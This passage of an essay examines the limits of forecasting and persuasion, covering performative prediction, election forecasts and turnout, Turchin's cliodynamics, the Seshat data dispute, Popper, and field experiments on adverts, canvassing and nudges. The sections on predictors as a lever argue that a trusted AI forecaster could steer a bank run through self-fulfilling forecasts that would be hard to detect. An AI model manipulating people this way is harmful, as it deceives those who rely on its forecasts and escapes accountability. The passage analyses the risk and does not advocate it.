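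Choosing at random among several models helps here too. Farina and Perdomo proved that a stable mixture always exists, however people react. In a second paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), they reduced the number of models that a developer has to try on real people to roughly

number of adjustable values × log(1 ÷ permitted error)

Each tenfold gain in accuracy therefore takes about the same number of extra trials. They also prove that, in the worst cases, no method can succeed with many fewer trials. So a forecaster that does not already know how people will react has to watch them react, however intelligent it is. Watching can also mislead, as in an example from *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026), where an app's existing users make its predictions come true but the wider population would make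 them false.

### Do election forecasts change turnout?

Election forecasts are a good place to look for large reactions because they reach millions of people who could easily prove them wrong. A forecast of an easy win might persuade people that their vote is not needed.

In 2010, Alan Gerber and colleagues randomly showed American voters one of two real polls about their state's election for governor, one suggesting a close race and the other a clear lead. The polls changed what people believed about the race but had no detectable effect on whether they voted. A much larger experiment in 2014 also found little effect.

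In a 2020 study, Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes found a stronger reaction in an online game where players had to pay a little to vote. Fewer players voted when the forecast gave one side a high probability of winning. The game isolates the effect of the forecast, but it leaves out habit, duty and party loyalty, which lead many people to vote in real elections.

The largest estimate comes from French overseas territories, where some people used to vote after the mainland result was known. Rebecca Morton and colleagues (2015) estimated that this lowered turnout by about 11 percentage points. The study was not a randomised experiment, and near-certain news of the result is much stronger information than a forecast. The studies suggest that ordinary polls have little effect on turnout, but that news that the contest is over can change it a lot.

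A forecast can change the winner only if it also affects one side more than the other. Suppose 52% of voters prefer candidate A, and 60% of each side would normally vote. If a forecast of an easy win lowers turnout among A's supporters to 58%, A still wins with 51.2% of the vote. The same drop in turnout would defeat a candidate with 50.5% support, but forecasters would seldom predict an easy win for that candidate. *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910* reports that researchers still disagree about whether forecasts usually move voters toward or away from the leading candidate, and suggests that the answer may vary by country and type of election.

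### A limit on a superior predictor, or a lever

The examples of matching pennies and the woman with the buttons support the view that reflexivity would limit a superior intelligence. Extra intelligence doesn't help in either case, and both situations would become more common if people knew that a powerful predictor was studying them. Competitors would randomise, and traders would copy any forecast that made money. Two equally capable AIs trying to outguess each other would be in the same position as two good penalty takers.

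Most of these limits apply to a predictor that has to announce its forecasts, but announcing them also gives it power. Whoever chooses the announcement completely controls the woman who always does the opposite of what is predicted, at least until she realises what is happening.

A forecaster has the most power over a crowd when several forecasts would each come true. Suppose that when a forecaster predicts that a share p of a bank's depositors will withdraw their money, a share f(p) = 3p² − 2p³ does so. Forecasts of 0%, 50% and 100% would each come true, but the 50% forecast would have to be exact, because a forecast of 30% leads 22% to withdraw and a forecast of 70% leads 78% to. A forecaster whom depositors trust can therefore save the bank by predicting 0% or ruin it by predicting 100%, and be correct either way.

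An observer who says nothing is worse off when predictions can be self-fulfilling. The political scientist Pepinsky and Christopher Gandrud argue that financial crises are hard to predict because they are self-fulfilling, and a small accident may decide whether a run begins. Expectations are also self-fulfilling in Palacio-Vera's model, where people copy what they expect others to do. In that model, a public forecast that people believe can be correct even when nobody could have made a correct private one.

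An honest forecaster still has this power. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, propose training an AI in a way that ignores how its predictions change the world, so that it has no incentive to exaggerate and settles on forecasts that come true. In the bank example, more than one forecast would come true, so the AI would still have to settle on one. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) includes a limiting case in which every possible forecast would fulfil itself, so requiring accuracy does not restrict the forecaster at all.

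The bridge example shows a limit on using forecasts to influence people. Only one forecast comes true there, so a station that wanted to fill the bridge would have to broadcast a false one. A forecast of 0% would bring 70% of drivers to the bridge on the first morning, but drivers would soon stop listening to the station. People can also check some claims for themselves, which is partly why the false rankings in Music Lab lost their influence over the popularity of the best songs.

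Competition further reduces a predictor's power to change people's behaviour. Morgenstern already saw that a single dominant forecast would have more effect than several competing ones. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner define a company's "performative power" as the most it can change people's behaviour, on average, by changing its algorithm. In a simple model they describe, two companies offering identical services have no such power, because users can leave either one. Real rivals are seldom identical, however, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also describe an estimate, based partly on assumed figures, that Google could shift about 30% of a competing shopping site's traffic by moving the site down the search results.

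Reflexivity therefore firmly limits announced predictions about people who want to defy them, and predictions about contests in which people can randomise. But it helps a forecaster whom everybody trusts when people mostly want to do what others will do, as with banks, currencies and some political movements. Manipulation by such a forecaster would also be hard to detect. Merton warned that a self-fulfilling prophecy produces a "reign of error", because the prophet can cite what happened as proof of having been right. Depositors who lost their savings after a forecast of collapse would see that the forecast had come true. To discover the manipulation, they would need to know what would have happened if the forecaster had predicted calm.

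## Can there be a predictive science of history?

In Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* stories, which began to appear in 1942, the mathematician Hari Seldon invents "psychohistory", a science that gives the probabilities of future events for whole civilisations. Seldon foresees the fall of a galactic empire and plans to shorten the dark age that will follow. He keeps his predictions secret so that people won't react to them. Psychohistory also requires an enormous population.

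That condition comes from the physics of gases. Nobody can predict where one molecule in a bottle will be a second from now, but the pressure on the glass hardly changes, because the random motions of countless molecules average out. Asimov supposed that the unpredictable actions of countless people would average out too.

### When individual chance averages out

As with the 10,000 people who might move house in an earlier example, individual chances average out if people decide independently. But people talk to one another and read the same news. If N people each have a chance p of acting, and any two decisions have a correlation of ρ, then:

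typical error in the share ≈ √(p(1 − p) × (1/N + ρ))

Suppose a million workers each have a 50% chance of joining a strike. If their decisions are uncorrelated, the typical error in forecasting the share who join is 0.05 percentage points. If the correlation between any two workers' decisions is 0.01, the typical error is 5 points. It would still be 5 points with a billion workers, because a larger population averages out only the independent differences between workers. To do better, a forecaster would have to predict whatever moves the workers together, such as next month's news.

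Averaging also fails when a few people matter far more than the rest. In Asimov's fiction, Seldon's plan fails because of a single mutant, the Mule, who can control other people's emotions. *When ripples become tidal waves* (Clarke, 2026) gives real examples. In 1618, Protestant nobles threw three men out of a window in Prague and set off a war that killed millions. In 1914, Archduke Franz Ferdinand's driver took a wrong turn into the path of an assassin.

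A science of history has a better chance of predicting birth rates, wages and debts, which change slowly, than of predicting the outbreak of a particular war.

### Pressures that build up slowly

Peter Turchin, an ecologist who turned to history, has made the best-known attempt at a predictive science of history. He calls it cliodynamics, after Clio, the Greek muse of history. Its main theory of political crises, structural-demographic theory, began with the sociologist Jack Goldstone. In *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, Turchin and Korotayev (2020) compare revolutions to earthquakes. They accept that the trigger may be impossible to predict, but think researchers can measure the pressure beforehand.

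In the theory, trouble starts when wages grow more slowly than the economy. Ordinary people fall behind, and they are easier to mobilise if many of them are young and live in cities. The elite gets the money that no longer goes to workers, so more people get rich enough to join it. Eventually there are too many of them for the positions available, and some of those who miss out turn against the system. Meanwhile, the state runs up debts and loses the public's trust.

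Turchin and Korotayev multiply three quantities to get a Political Stress Indicator:

| Part of the index | How they calculate it |
|---|---|
| Popular immiseration | (1 ÷ relative wage) × share living in cities × share aged 20 to 29 |
| Competition within the elite | (1 ÷ relative elite income) × (elite share of population ÷ government jobs per person) |
| State fiscal distress | (national debt ÷ GDP) × share of people who distrust the government |

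"Relative" means divided by GDP per person. Because the parts are multiplied together, a 50% rise in each makes the index about 3.4 times as large.

The elite part has a built-in delay. If w is the relative wage, λ the share of the population in work, e the elite's share of the population and s the number of government jobs per person, the formulas combine to give:

elite competition = e² ÷ (s × (1 − wλ))

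Suppose half the population works and the relative wage falls from 1 to 0.8. The elite's share of output rises from 50% to 60%, so at first each member of the elite gets more and competition among them eases. But in the model the elite keeps growing as long as wages stay below a certain level. Once it has grown by about 10%, competition returns to its original level, and if the elite doubles, competition quadruples. This fits Turchin and Korotayev's remark that many golden ages were golden only for the elite.

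Multiplying the parts is a modelling choice, and the index does not convert into a probability of civil war. Turchin and Korotayev also calculated the size and income of the American elite from wages instead of counting its members, so two of the three parts depend on the same wage data. Turchin explains in *History's Lessons* that he found several possible stand-ins for many variables. Agreement among them makes a trend more believable, but having a choice also makes it easier to end up with measures that suit the theory.

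### The forecast for 2020

In 2010, the journal *Nature* asked scientists to forecast the next decade. Turchin replied that the decade was "likely to be a period of growing instability" in the United States and western Europe. He writes in *The Science behind My Forecast for 2020* that he already had a working model but published the details later because the letter had to be very short.

Turchin and Korotayev checked the forecast against an archive of riots and anti-government demonstrations of more than about 100 people. The yearly numbers of both rose roughly tenfold after 2010 in the United States and in Britain. Increases were similar in France, Italy and Spain. The data ended in 2018, before the pandemic and the protests over the police killing of George Floyd.

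The forecast deserves credit for going against the trend. Unrest in these countries had been falling for 25 to 40 years, so extending the trend would have given the wrong prediction. But the letter gave no probability and no numerical threshold for failure. Unrest was also so low in 2010 that it had much more room to rise than to fall. And it rose in all five countries, perhaps because the same pressures had built up in each, or perhaps because they shared some other cause, such as the financial crisis or phones that made protests easier to organise.

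A much cruder method, adding 50 years to the date of the last peak in violence, would also have predicted unrest around 2020. Turchin (2012), in *Dynamics of political instability in the United States, 1780–2010*, analysed 1,590 violent events and found a much longer wave as well as a shorter cycle that peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970. Turchin and Korotayev left the shorter cycle out of their model and advise against forecasting by counting the years since the last outbreak. They may be right, but one successful forecast for 2020 can't show whether wages, elites and debt predict unrest better than counting years does. Before 2020, the economist Robin Hanson wrote on his blog Overcoming Bias that the cycles only "mildly" raised his expectation of unrest.

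Suppose someone gives the theory a 20% chance of being right, and thinks the forecast had a 90% chance of success if the theory was right and a 40% chance if it was wrong. After the forecast succeeds, they should raise their estimate for the theory from 20% to 36%. These figures are illustrative, but one successful vague forecast should raise most people's confidence by about that much.

Turchin and Korotayev rely more on history. Researchers have studied at least twenty crises in detail, from the fall of the Roman Republic to the French Revolution, and found the expected pressures. Turchin and Korotayev admit that the earliest tests were partly circular, because Goldstone had used some of the same data to build the theory. Most later tests used new data. However, nearly all of these studies cover places where a crisis happened. If 20 crises all followed high stress, but 60 calm periods also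 had high stress, a warning based on stress would be right only a quarter of the time. In *Crises Averted*, Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) have begun to study the missing cases, with a few past societies that came under the same pressures but reformed in time to avoid a crisis.

### A forecast with numbers

Turchin made a much riskier forecast in January 2017, in *A Quantitative Prediction for Political Violence in the 2020s*. He expected more than 100 deadly events of political violence in the United States in five years, and more than five deaths per million people. "If violence doesn't exceed these thresholds by 2025," he wrote, the theory "is wrong". He added that the forecast would no longer hold if he ended up testifying before Congress, since warning people about violence can prevent it.

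Nine years later, in *Revisiting a 2017 Prediction*, Turchin called the prediction fulfilled because the latest five-year total had just passed 100 events, but he did not mention deaths. Seshat's *US Political Violence Database*, which his team maintains, lists 97 events from January 2021 to July 2025, with 349 deaths. That is about one death per million people, a fifth of the threshold he set in 2017, so the prediction met only the threshold for events. Turchin had warned that modern medicine saves more gunshot victims, but this would explain the whole shortfall only if doctors saved four out of five people who would once have died.

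Even the pass is doubtful, because the margin is small and the database is unfinished and seems to list one shooting in Jacksonville twice. The theory is mainly about groups fighting for power, but only four of the 97 events are riots. Most are attacks by one or a few people, including 16 at schools, universities or workplaces. Turchin acknowledges that individuals now commit most of the violence. A reader of the 2017 post had already pointed out that such rampages occurred about 70 times every five years, so the threshold of 100 was closer than it looked.

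Turchin had also explained that counting deaths was risky because one large event can change the total for a whole period. In American political violence since 1780, most events killed few people and a few killed very many. His point is fair, but it also means that the theory gives little help in predicting how bad a crisis will be.

### Gaps in the record

Any science of history also needs reliable data about the past. Seshat, the databank that Turchin helped build, records what historians know about past societies as entries that a computer can compare. Clarke reports that his team has gathered 80,000 pieces of data over more than a decade and uses AI to collect and classify them, but not yet to make predictions.

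In 2019, the anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse, Turchin and others used Seshat to ask whether belief in gods who punish wrongdoing helped large societies form. They compared 414 societies from 30 regions, spanning 10,000 years, and concluded in *Nature* that such gods appeared only after societies had grown past about a million people.

Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, found that 490 of the 801 entries on these gods, or 61%, were originally "unknown". The 2019 analysis had counted all of them as "no such gods" without saying so. When Beheim and colleagues used only the known entries, the result reversed, and the gods came before the growth in complexity. It also reversed when they kept the original method but moved each first appearance of these gods back by a century.

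The gaps were not random, because small societies without writing left few records of their beliefs. The date when a god "appears" in the data may therefore be the date when someone arrived who could write about it. In Hawaii, that was when Europeans came, although ethnographic evidence suggests that Hawaiians had believed in punishing spirits long before.

Whitehouse and his co-authors retracted the paper in 2021. They accepted that they had handled the unknown entries wrongly but maintained that their conclusion was sound. *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data* (Whitehouse, François and colleagues, 2021) used an expanded and corrected version of the database and again found that the largest increases in complexity came before moralizing gods. Beheim told Retraction Watch (2021) that he had objected less to the conclusion than to the failure to report how much data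 was missing.

Slingerland raised a broader complaint in *Historians Respond to Whitehouse et al. (2019)*, warning that the coding showed so little appreciation of historical scholarship that it could permanently alienate the historians whose help such projects need. Turchin, Whitehouse and Larson replied in *Big Gods and big science* that most commentators on the corrected study broadly accepted its conclusions, and that the dispute had shown the benefits as well as the pitfalls of combining history with science.

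The episode reflects better on Seshat than on the 2019 paper, because the data and code were public and critics could find the mistake. But it also shows how much a conclusion about the distant past can depend on guesses about missing entries. A more capable intelligence would guess better, and might learn something from pottery or genes, but it would still have no written records where none were made.

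### Popper's argument about future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper believed that no amount of data would be enough. He claimed to have shown, "for strictly logical reasons", that nobody can predict the future course of history. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out the core of his proof:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
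2. We cannot predict, by rational or scientific methods, how our knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore we cannot predict the future course of history.

The second step relies on the idea that anyone who could describe next century's discoveries in full would already have made them. Popper thought this applied to machines too, because no predictor can work out its own future results before it gets them.

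Popper's argument is convincing about the content of future discoveries, but not about everything else. For decades, engineers forecast that computer chips would get cheaper without knowing how later engineers would manage it. A forecaster can also give probabilities. In 1940, a physicist who couldn't build an atomic bomb could still have thought one fairly likely within ten years. And many short-run outcomes, such as the number of pensioners in five years, hardly depend on new knowledge. The argument rules out a complete and certain account of the long-run future, but not forecasts like Turchin's, which concern the chance of unrest within a decade.

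Popper himself accepted that social scientists could predict what would happen under stated conditions. Clarke describes a recent example in which the economist Antonio Coppola trained an AI model on 20 years of investors' holdings up to 2019. The model accurately forecast which markets would see the heaviest selling in 2020. It could do this without predicting the pandemic because it only had to predict where a shock would do the most damage.

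Part of Popper's argument would not apply to a superior intelligence. A teacher can predict what a class will know by the summer, and an AI far ahead of human scientists could predict some of their discoveries. But if the AI's own discoveries were changing society, it would have to predict those too, and Popper's argument would still apply.

Popper also objected, in a passage quoted by Farnam Street, that human history is a single process, and that nobody could learn from watching one caterpillar that it will turn into a butterfly. Turchin responds by comparing many states, each with its own rises and crises. This works as long as the states are reasonably separate. Rome and Han China were nearly separate, but modern countries trade, copy one another's protests and spread financial crises to one another, as Turchin and Korotayev admit.

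Turchin also insists that he makes scientific predictions, not prophecies. In his view, a forecast should come true only if the theory is correct and no unexpected event interferes. This condition is reasonable, but it lets forecasters blame any failure on a surprise unless they said beforehand which surprises would excuse it.

### What a fair test would require

Forecasts for one country cannot show whether a predictive science of history is possible, and rival theories already disagree. Turchin told the *Financial Times* that Western countries were in more danger of a major outbreak of violence than Russia, according to Fortune (2024). Zeng, Blank and Schroeder disputed his picture of looming political crisis in *Using AI to model future societal instability* (2025). They extended trends in working-age population and public finances for the United States, Sweden, India and China. They expect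 the worst strain in China, where the working-age share of the population should fall by about 15 percentage points between 2010 and 2050. They foresee a spending crisis there and social tensions in the other three countries.

Turchin's team plans to publish forecasts for twelve present-day countries. To make these a fair test, the team would have to fix the dates, the data source and the definition of a crisis in advance, and give a probability for each country. The forecasts should also have to beat a simple baseline, such as how often similar countries have had crises.

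Twelve countries may be too few. Suppose one country in five has a major crisis each decade, so the baseline gives every country a 20% chance. The theory gives half of them 35% and the other half 5%. If countries are independent, the theory's chance of getting a better Brier score than the baseline is:

| Countries | If the theory's probabilities are right | If every country's chance is really 20% |
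|---|---|---|
| 12 | 85% | 35% |
| 100 | 98% | 3% |

With twelve countries, a worthless theory would win more than a third of the time. Even 100 countries might not be enough in practice, because crises spread, as they did across six countries in the Arab Spring. Such a cluster provides less evidence than six separate crises would.

Researchers would have to wait ten years for those results, but they could start by testing the formula on past societies. They could settle the formula now, pick societies at random, including calm ones, and have historians estimate wages, elite numbers and state debts without knowing which societies the formula had marked as dangerous. Historians usually know what happened to a society, so they would need to work from records made before the crisis and enter "unknown" where records are missing.

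## How much do advertising, campaigns and nudges change behaviour?

One way to measure a message's influence is to send it to a random half of a group and then compare the two halves. Companies, campaigns and governments have done this with thousands or even millions of people. Most of the effects they found were no more than a few percentage points, though some were large.

### What adverts do to sales

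In 2012, the economists Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis tested whether eBay's adverts on search engines were worth their cost. eBay first stopped buying adverts on searches for its own name. Clicks on the free search results replaced about 99.5% of the lost clicks, because people who search for "eBay" already intend to visit the site. The company then switched off adverts for other searches in a random selection of American regions. Sales there barely fell, and the estimates imply that eBay had been losing about 63 cents of every dollar it spent on these adverts.

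Comparing spending with sales, without an experiment, would have put the return at well over 1,000%, because the adverts mostly reached people who were about to buy anyway. The adverts did attract some new and occasional customers, so a less famous company might have gained more.

Television adverts also have small effects on average. *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) studied 288 brands of packaged goods sold in American shops. It estimated each brand's advertising elasticity, the percentage by which sales rise when advertising rises by 1%. The median was 0.014, so doubling a typical brand's advertising would raise its sales by about 1%. Reviews of earlier published studies had found averages above 0.15, which would mean a rise of about 11%.

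The researchers relied on accidental variation in advertising rather than a randomised experiment. Broadcasters sell most advertising slots in bulk and long in advance, so some regions get extra adverts in a given week for reasons unrelated to local demand. The researchers estimate that for more than 80% of the brands, an extra week of adverts cost more than it earned. But they measured the effect of somewhat more or less advertising for goods that shops already stocked, so their results are weak evidence about advertising the launch of a product nobody has heard of.

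### How a 5% lift becomes a profit

Small effects can still pay. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, give an example based on typical figures from 19 online experiments with large American retailers. A campaign costs 14 cents per person. Over two weeks, the average person spends $7 with the retailer, and half of any extra sales is gross profit. If the adverts raise average spending by 35 cents, or 5%, then:

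- extra gross profit = $0.35 × 0.5 = $0.175 per person
- profit after paying for the adverts = $0.175 − $0.14 = $0.035 per person
- return on the money spent = 0.035 ÷ 0.14 = 25%

With a million people, the retailer would make $35,000 on a campaign costing $140,000. But it would have trouble finding out that it had done so. Most people buy nothing in a given fortnight and a few spend hundreds of dollars, so the standard deviation of spending, a measure of how widely it varies, is $75. With N people in each of two groups, the strength of the evidence is

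t = (lift ÷ standard deviation) × √(N ÷ 2)

Lewis and Rao count an effect as detected if t is above 1.65. With a million people in each group, t should be about 3.3, well above that threshold. With 100,000 in each, it should be about 1.04, and the experiment would fail to detect the effect of this very profitable campaign 74% of the time.

Distinguishing a 25% return from breaking even is much harder. The two differ by only 7 cents of sales per person, a fifth of the original lift, so equally strong evidence would take 25 times as many people, or 50 million in total. In the published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), the range of uncertainty about the return was more than 100 percentage points wide in the typical experiment.

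The size of the advertising industry is therefore poor evidence that adverts are powerful, since most advertisers can't tell whether theirs work. The same noise weakens the argument that an AI could become extremely persuasive by practising on millions of people. However clever it was, the AI would need enormous samples to learn what changes people's total spending. Predicting their purchases would help, because the sample needed is proportional to the variation left unexplained, but the AI would have to predict half the variation in individual spending to halve the sample.

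### Election campaigns

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined the results of 40 field studies of adverts, mail, phone calls and doorstep visits in American elections. The table's last column gives the range of average effects reasonably compatible with the data.

| Election and timing | Average effect on support, in percentage points | 95% interval |
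|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.1 | −0.3 to 0.6 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.1 | −0.2 to 4.5 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.6 | −2.5 to 1.4 |
| Primary election | 4.5 | −1.4 to 10.4 |
| Ballot measure | 3.2 | 1.4 to 5.0 |

Kalla and Broockman's (2018) best guess is that contact late in a general election wins over about one voter in 800. They then ran nine studies with a canvassing organisation, and the average effect in general elections was again about zero. The same organisation raised support for its candidate by about 11 percentage points in a 2015 primary for mayor of Philadelphia, so bad canvassing can't explain the result.

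Kalla and Broockman think the difference comes from party labels. In a general election, most voters can follow their party, and by the last weeks they have already heard anything else they want to know. In a primary, all the candidates belong to the same party, so a conversation can give voters information they lack. Early persuasion in general elections also tends to wear off. In Ohio in 2016, visits in late August raised support for a Senate candidate by about six points, but the effect had disappeared by election day.

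Careful targeting may be an exception. The canvassing organisation used early experiments to find which kinds of voters responded, then concentrated on them. In one state this brought an extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations, according to the Scholars Strategy Network (2017). Kalla and Broockman are more cautious because the evidence for the later visits came from comparing voters over time, without random assignment. They accept that the result may be a fluke.

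Adverts in the 2016 presidential campaign had similarly small effects on different groups of voters. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small*, repeated the same experiment throughout the campaign to check whether a small average hid large effects on some people. They showed 34,000 people either campaign adverts, of which they tested 49, or an advert for car insurance. The campaign adverts moved opinions of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, the latter too small to distinguish from zero. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded about equally, as did people in closely fought states and elsewhere. The largest positive estimate from any single week was only 0.43 points on the five-point scale, according to *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*, which corrects several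 figures but none of the conclusions.

*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) found more variation in a larger archive of 617 adverts, which left-leaning campaigns had tested on over 500,000 people. The average advert moved voting intentions by 2.3 percentage points in the 2018 races for lower offices, 1.2 points in the equivalent 2020 races and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. An advert's true effect was typically about 50% above or below the average. Popular theories about tone, emotion or the choice of speaker were little help in predicting which adverts worked best, so campaigns had to test the adverts.

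These figures allow a rough estimate of how much better a perfect judge of adverts could do. In the presidential race, the standard deviation of the true effects was 0.3 points. If the effects followed a bell curve, the best of 100 adverts would move about 1.6% of viewers and the best of 1,000 about 1.8%. Searching through more adverts of the same kind soon adds little, though someone might invent a better kind. In the 2018 races, where effects varied more, the best of 100 would move about 6%. All these effects come from surveys that people answered straight after watching, and Hewitt and colleagues expect much smaller ones in real campaigns. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) compared real vote shares in areas with and without a set of digital adverts and found only a small effect.

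### Removing the adverts from Facebook

Most experiments add one advert to the many that people already see. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, instead replaced all political adverts with other adverts. They did this for random subsets of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users in the six weeks before the 2020 American election. They detected no effect on turnout, polarisation or opinions of Donald Trump. The data rule out a change in those opinions of more than 0.024 standard deviations, which would move a typical participant from the 50th percentile to about the 51st.

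This evidence is better for judging what campaigns did than what adverts could do, because only 26% of the presidential adverts people saw on Facebook aimed to persuade. Another 46% asked for money, and both parties advertised mostly to their own supporters.

A tiny effect per person can still be good value. In a summary for the Cato Institute, the researchers report that $1,000 of extra spending on a party's adverts gained it at most 30 net votes. Earlier research had put television at about six votes per $1,000. The experiment therefore can't rule out that Facebook adverts won five times as many votes per dollar as television, or that they won none. At the upper limit, $18,000 would have gained about 540 votes, roughly Bush's margin in Florida in 2000.

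Removing the platforms altogether had somewhat clearer effects. *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott and Gentzkow, 2024) reports a separate experiment in which people who gave up either platform participated less in politics, mainly online. Those who gave up Facebook also knew less about general news. When another experiment in the same project (listed by Tech Policy Press) removed reshared posts from people's feeds, they saw less political news, but their opinions did not detectably change.

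### Deep canvassing

Some conversations have lasting effects. In deep canvassing, a canvasser asks open questions, listens without judging and exchanges personal stories with the voter. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested the method in Miami in 2015, after helping to expose an earlier study of it as fabricated. Canvassers talked with 501 voters for about ten minutes, either about transgender people or, for comparison, about recycling. The conversations about transgender people reduced prejudice against them by more than prejudice against gay people had fallen in the United States between 1998 and 2012, and the effect was still present three months later.

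In 2020, Kalla and Broockman published three larger experiments with 6,869 voters, on attitudes to transgender people and unauthorised immigrants. The effects lasted at least four months but were only about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move a typical voter from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. When canvassers relied on arguments without exchanging stories, the researchers detected no effect.

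The durability is impressive compared with adverts whose effects fade within weeks. But these studies measured attitudes, mostly through surveys, among people willing to open the door and talk. They don't show that ten minutes of listening would get a committed Democrat to vote for a Republican.

### Nudges and the missing studies

A nudge changes how a choice is presented without banning any option or significantly changing its price. Examples include a reminder, a clearer letter, and fruit at eye level in a canteen. In January 2022, Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 studies of nudges and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, far larger than anything in the campaign experiments.

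Later that year, Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data and argued that most of this effect came from publication bias, which arises because journals prefer clear positive results. Suppose a nudge's true effect is 0.1 standard deviations and many teams test it with 50 people in each group. A team would need to observe an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations for it to be statistically significant. If journals publish only the significant successes, every published estimate will be about four times the true effect or more, even if nobody has cheated.

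After correcting for publication bias, Maier and colleagues estimated an average effect of 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14. The interventions were very different and their effects varied a great deal, so some nudges probably work well. The correction depends on a statistical model of which results went unpublished, and nobody can check that model against the missing studies.

Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022) avoided publication bias by obtaining the full records of two American "nudge units", teams that run trials for government agencies. The 126 trials covered 23 million people. On average, the nudges raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in 26 trials from academic journals. Publication bias explained most of the gap. Some of the rest probably came from differences in method, since academics more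 often approached people in person while the agencies relied on letters and emails.

An extra 1.4 percentage points is still useful when a letter costs almost nothing, since a million letters would change the behaviour of about 14,000 people. The reminders to New York students had an effect of 6.4 points, several times that of a usual government nudge.

### Why defaults do better than messages

In 2001, Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied an American company that had begun to enrol new employees in its pension plan automatically, while letting them opt out. Participation was 86%, compared with 49% among similar employees who had to sign up to join.

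A message changes behaviour only if someone reads it, agrees with it, remembers it and then acts. If 60% of the people who reach each step complete it, only 13% act. A default takes effect when people do nothing, so it benefits from the same laziness, forgetfulness and indecision that weaken a message.

Defaults do much less when people know what they want. In one American experiment, tax preparers gave low-income clients forms that put part of their refund into savings bonds unless they objected. This had no detectable effect on saving, probably because many clients had already planned how to spend the money. The gains from defaults can also shrink over time. In 2024, James Choi, David Laibson and colleagues estimated that automatic enrolment raises long-run saving by only about 0.6% of income, because people change jobs and withdraw what they had saved.

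Setting a default also requires control of the form. An employer can set one for its staff, but a rival company cannot, however persuasive its letters are. The 37-point gain in pension enrolment is therefore evidence of how much someone can change behaviour by arranging the choice, but only weak evidence about changing minds.

### Psychological targeting and Cambridge Analytica

Advertisers might persuade people better by matching adverts to personality traits inferred from their Facebook Likes. Sandra Matz, Michal Kosinski and two co-authors tested this in 2017 with three Facebook campaigns that reached over 3.5 million people. In one, they used Likes to find audiences of extraverted and introverted women, then showed them a beauty retailer's advert designed for one type or the other. Women whose advert matched their type were about 50% more likely to buy.

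The absolute gain was tiny. About 3.1 million women saw the adverts and 390 of them, or roughly 12 in 100,000, bought something. At that rate, a 50% advantage means about 15 buyers in 100,000 instead of 10.

Even this may exaggerate the benefit. Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson pointed out in 2018 that Facebook's software had chosen who within each audience saw which advert, by looking for the people most likely to respond to each one. The women who saw the extravert advert may therefore have differed from those who saw the other, even within the same audience. Matz and colleagues replied that this was highly unlikely to explain their results, but without random assignment the campaigns can't settle the matter.

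Ben Tappin and colleagues later used proper random assignment in survey experiments on political adverts. In the study where targeting worked better, showing different adverts to different kinds of people was at least 70% more persuasive on average than simpler strategies, though the advantage appeared mainly on one of the two issues tested. Using more than one fact about each person brought no detectable further gain. A detailed psychological profile may therefore add little to knowing, for example, which party someone supports.

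Cambridge Analytica became notorious for promising psychological profiles of voters. It obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users and worked for Ted Cruz and then Donald Trump in the 2016 presidential race. *The New York Times* reported that in an early test in Oklahoma, more than half of the voters the firm had identified as Cruz supporters preferred someone else. The firm's executives conceded that they had not used psychological profiles for Trump. The British Information Commissioner examined the firm's files and reported in 2020 that its methods were mostly familiar and that its staff had doubted some of its claims.

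Nobody has published a randomised test of the firm's work, so its effect is unknown. Trump won the three decisive states by fewer than 80,000 votes in total, so an effect too small for most studies to detect could have changed the result. But evidence from other campaigns gives no reason to think personality profiles had an unusually large effect.

### Stubborn people, rival campaigns or crude methods

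Small effects may occur because people are hard to influence, because rival campaigns cancel each other out, or because the methods were crude. To tell these explanations apart, researchers can vary the competition, the decision people face or the method while keeping the rest as similar as possible.

Kalla and Broockman reject the explanation that they found no effect because the two parties' campaigns cancel out. Suppose each party's canvassing wins over five voters in 100, leaving no net change. An experiment that withheld one party's visits from a random group would still find the five-point effect, because the other party wouldn't know which voters had been skipped. Competition could still matter if voters have heard so much from both sides that one more message adds nothing.

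Jörg Spenkuch and David Toniatti (2018) tested what happens when one party advertises more than the other. They compared neighbouring counties in different television markets, where similar voters saw different mixes of adverts. A typical imbalance in one party's favour shifted the gap between the parties' vote shares by about half a percentage point. This means that some of the influence of adverts is hidden when rival campaigns cancel each other out, but apparently not much.

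The nature of the decision matters more. The canvassers who gained 11 points in Philadelphia's primary had almost no effect in general elections, although all these contests were competitive. The obvious difference was the voters' attachment to a party. People therefore seem much harder to persuade on some decisions than on others, which counts against any single limit on persuasion.

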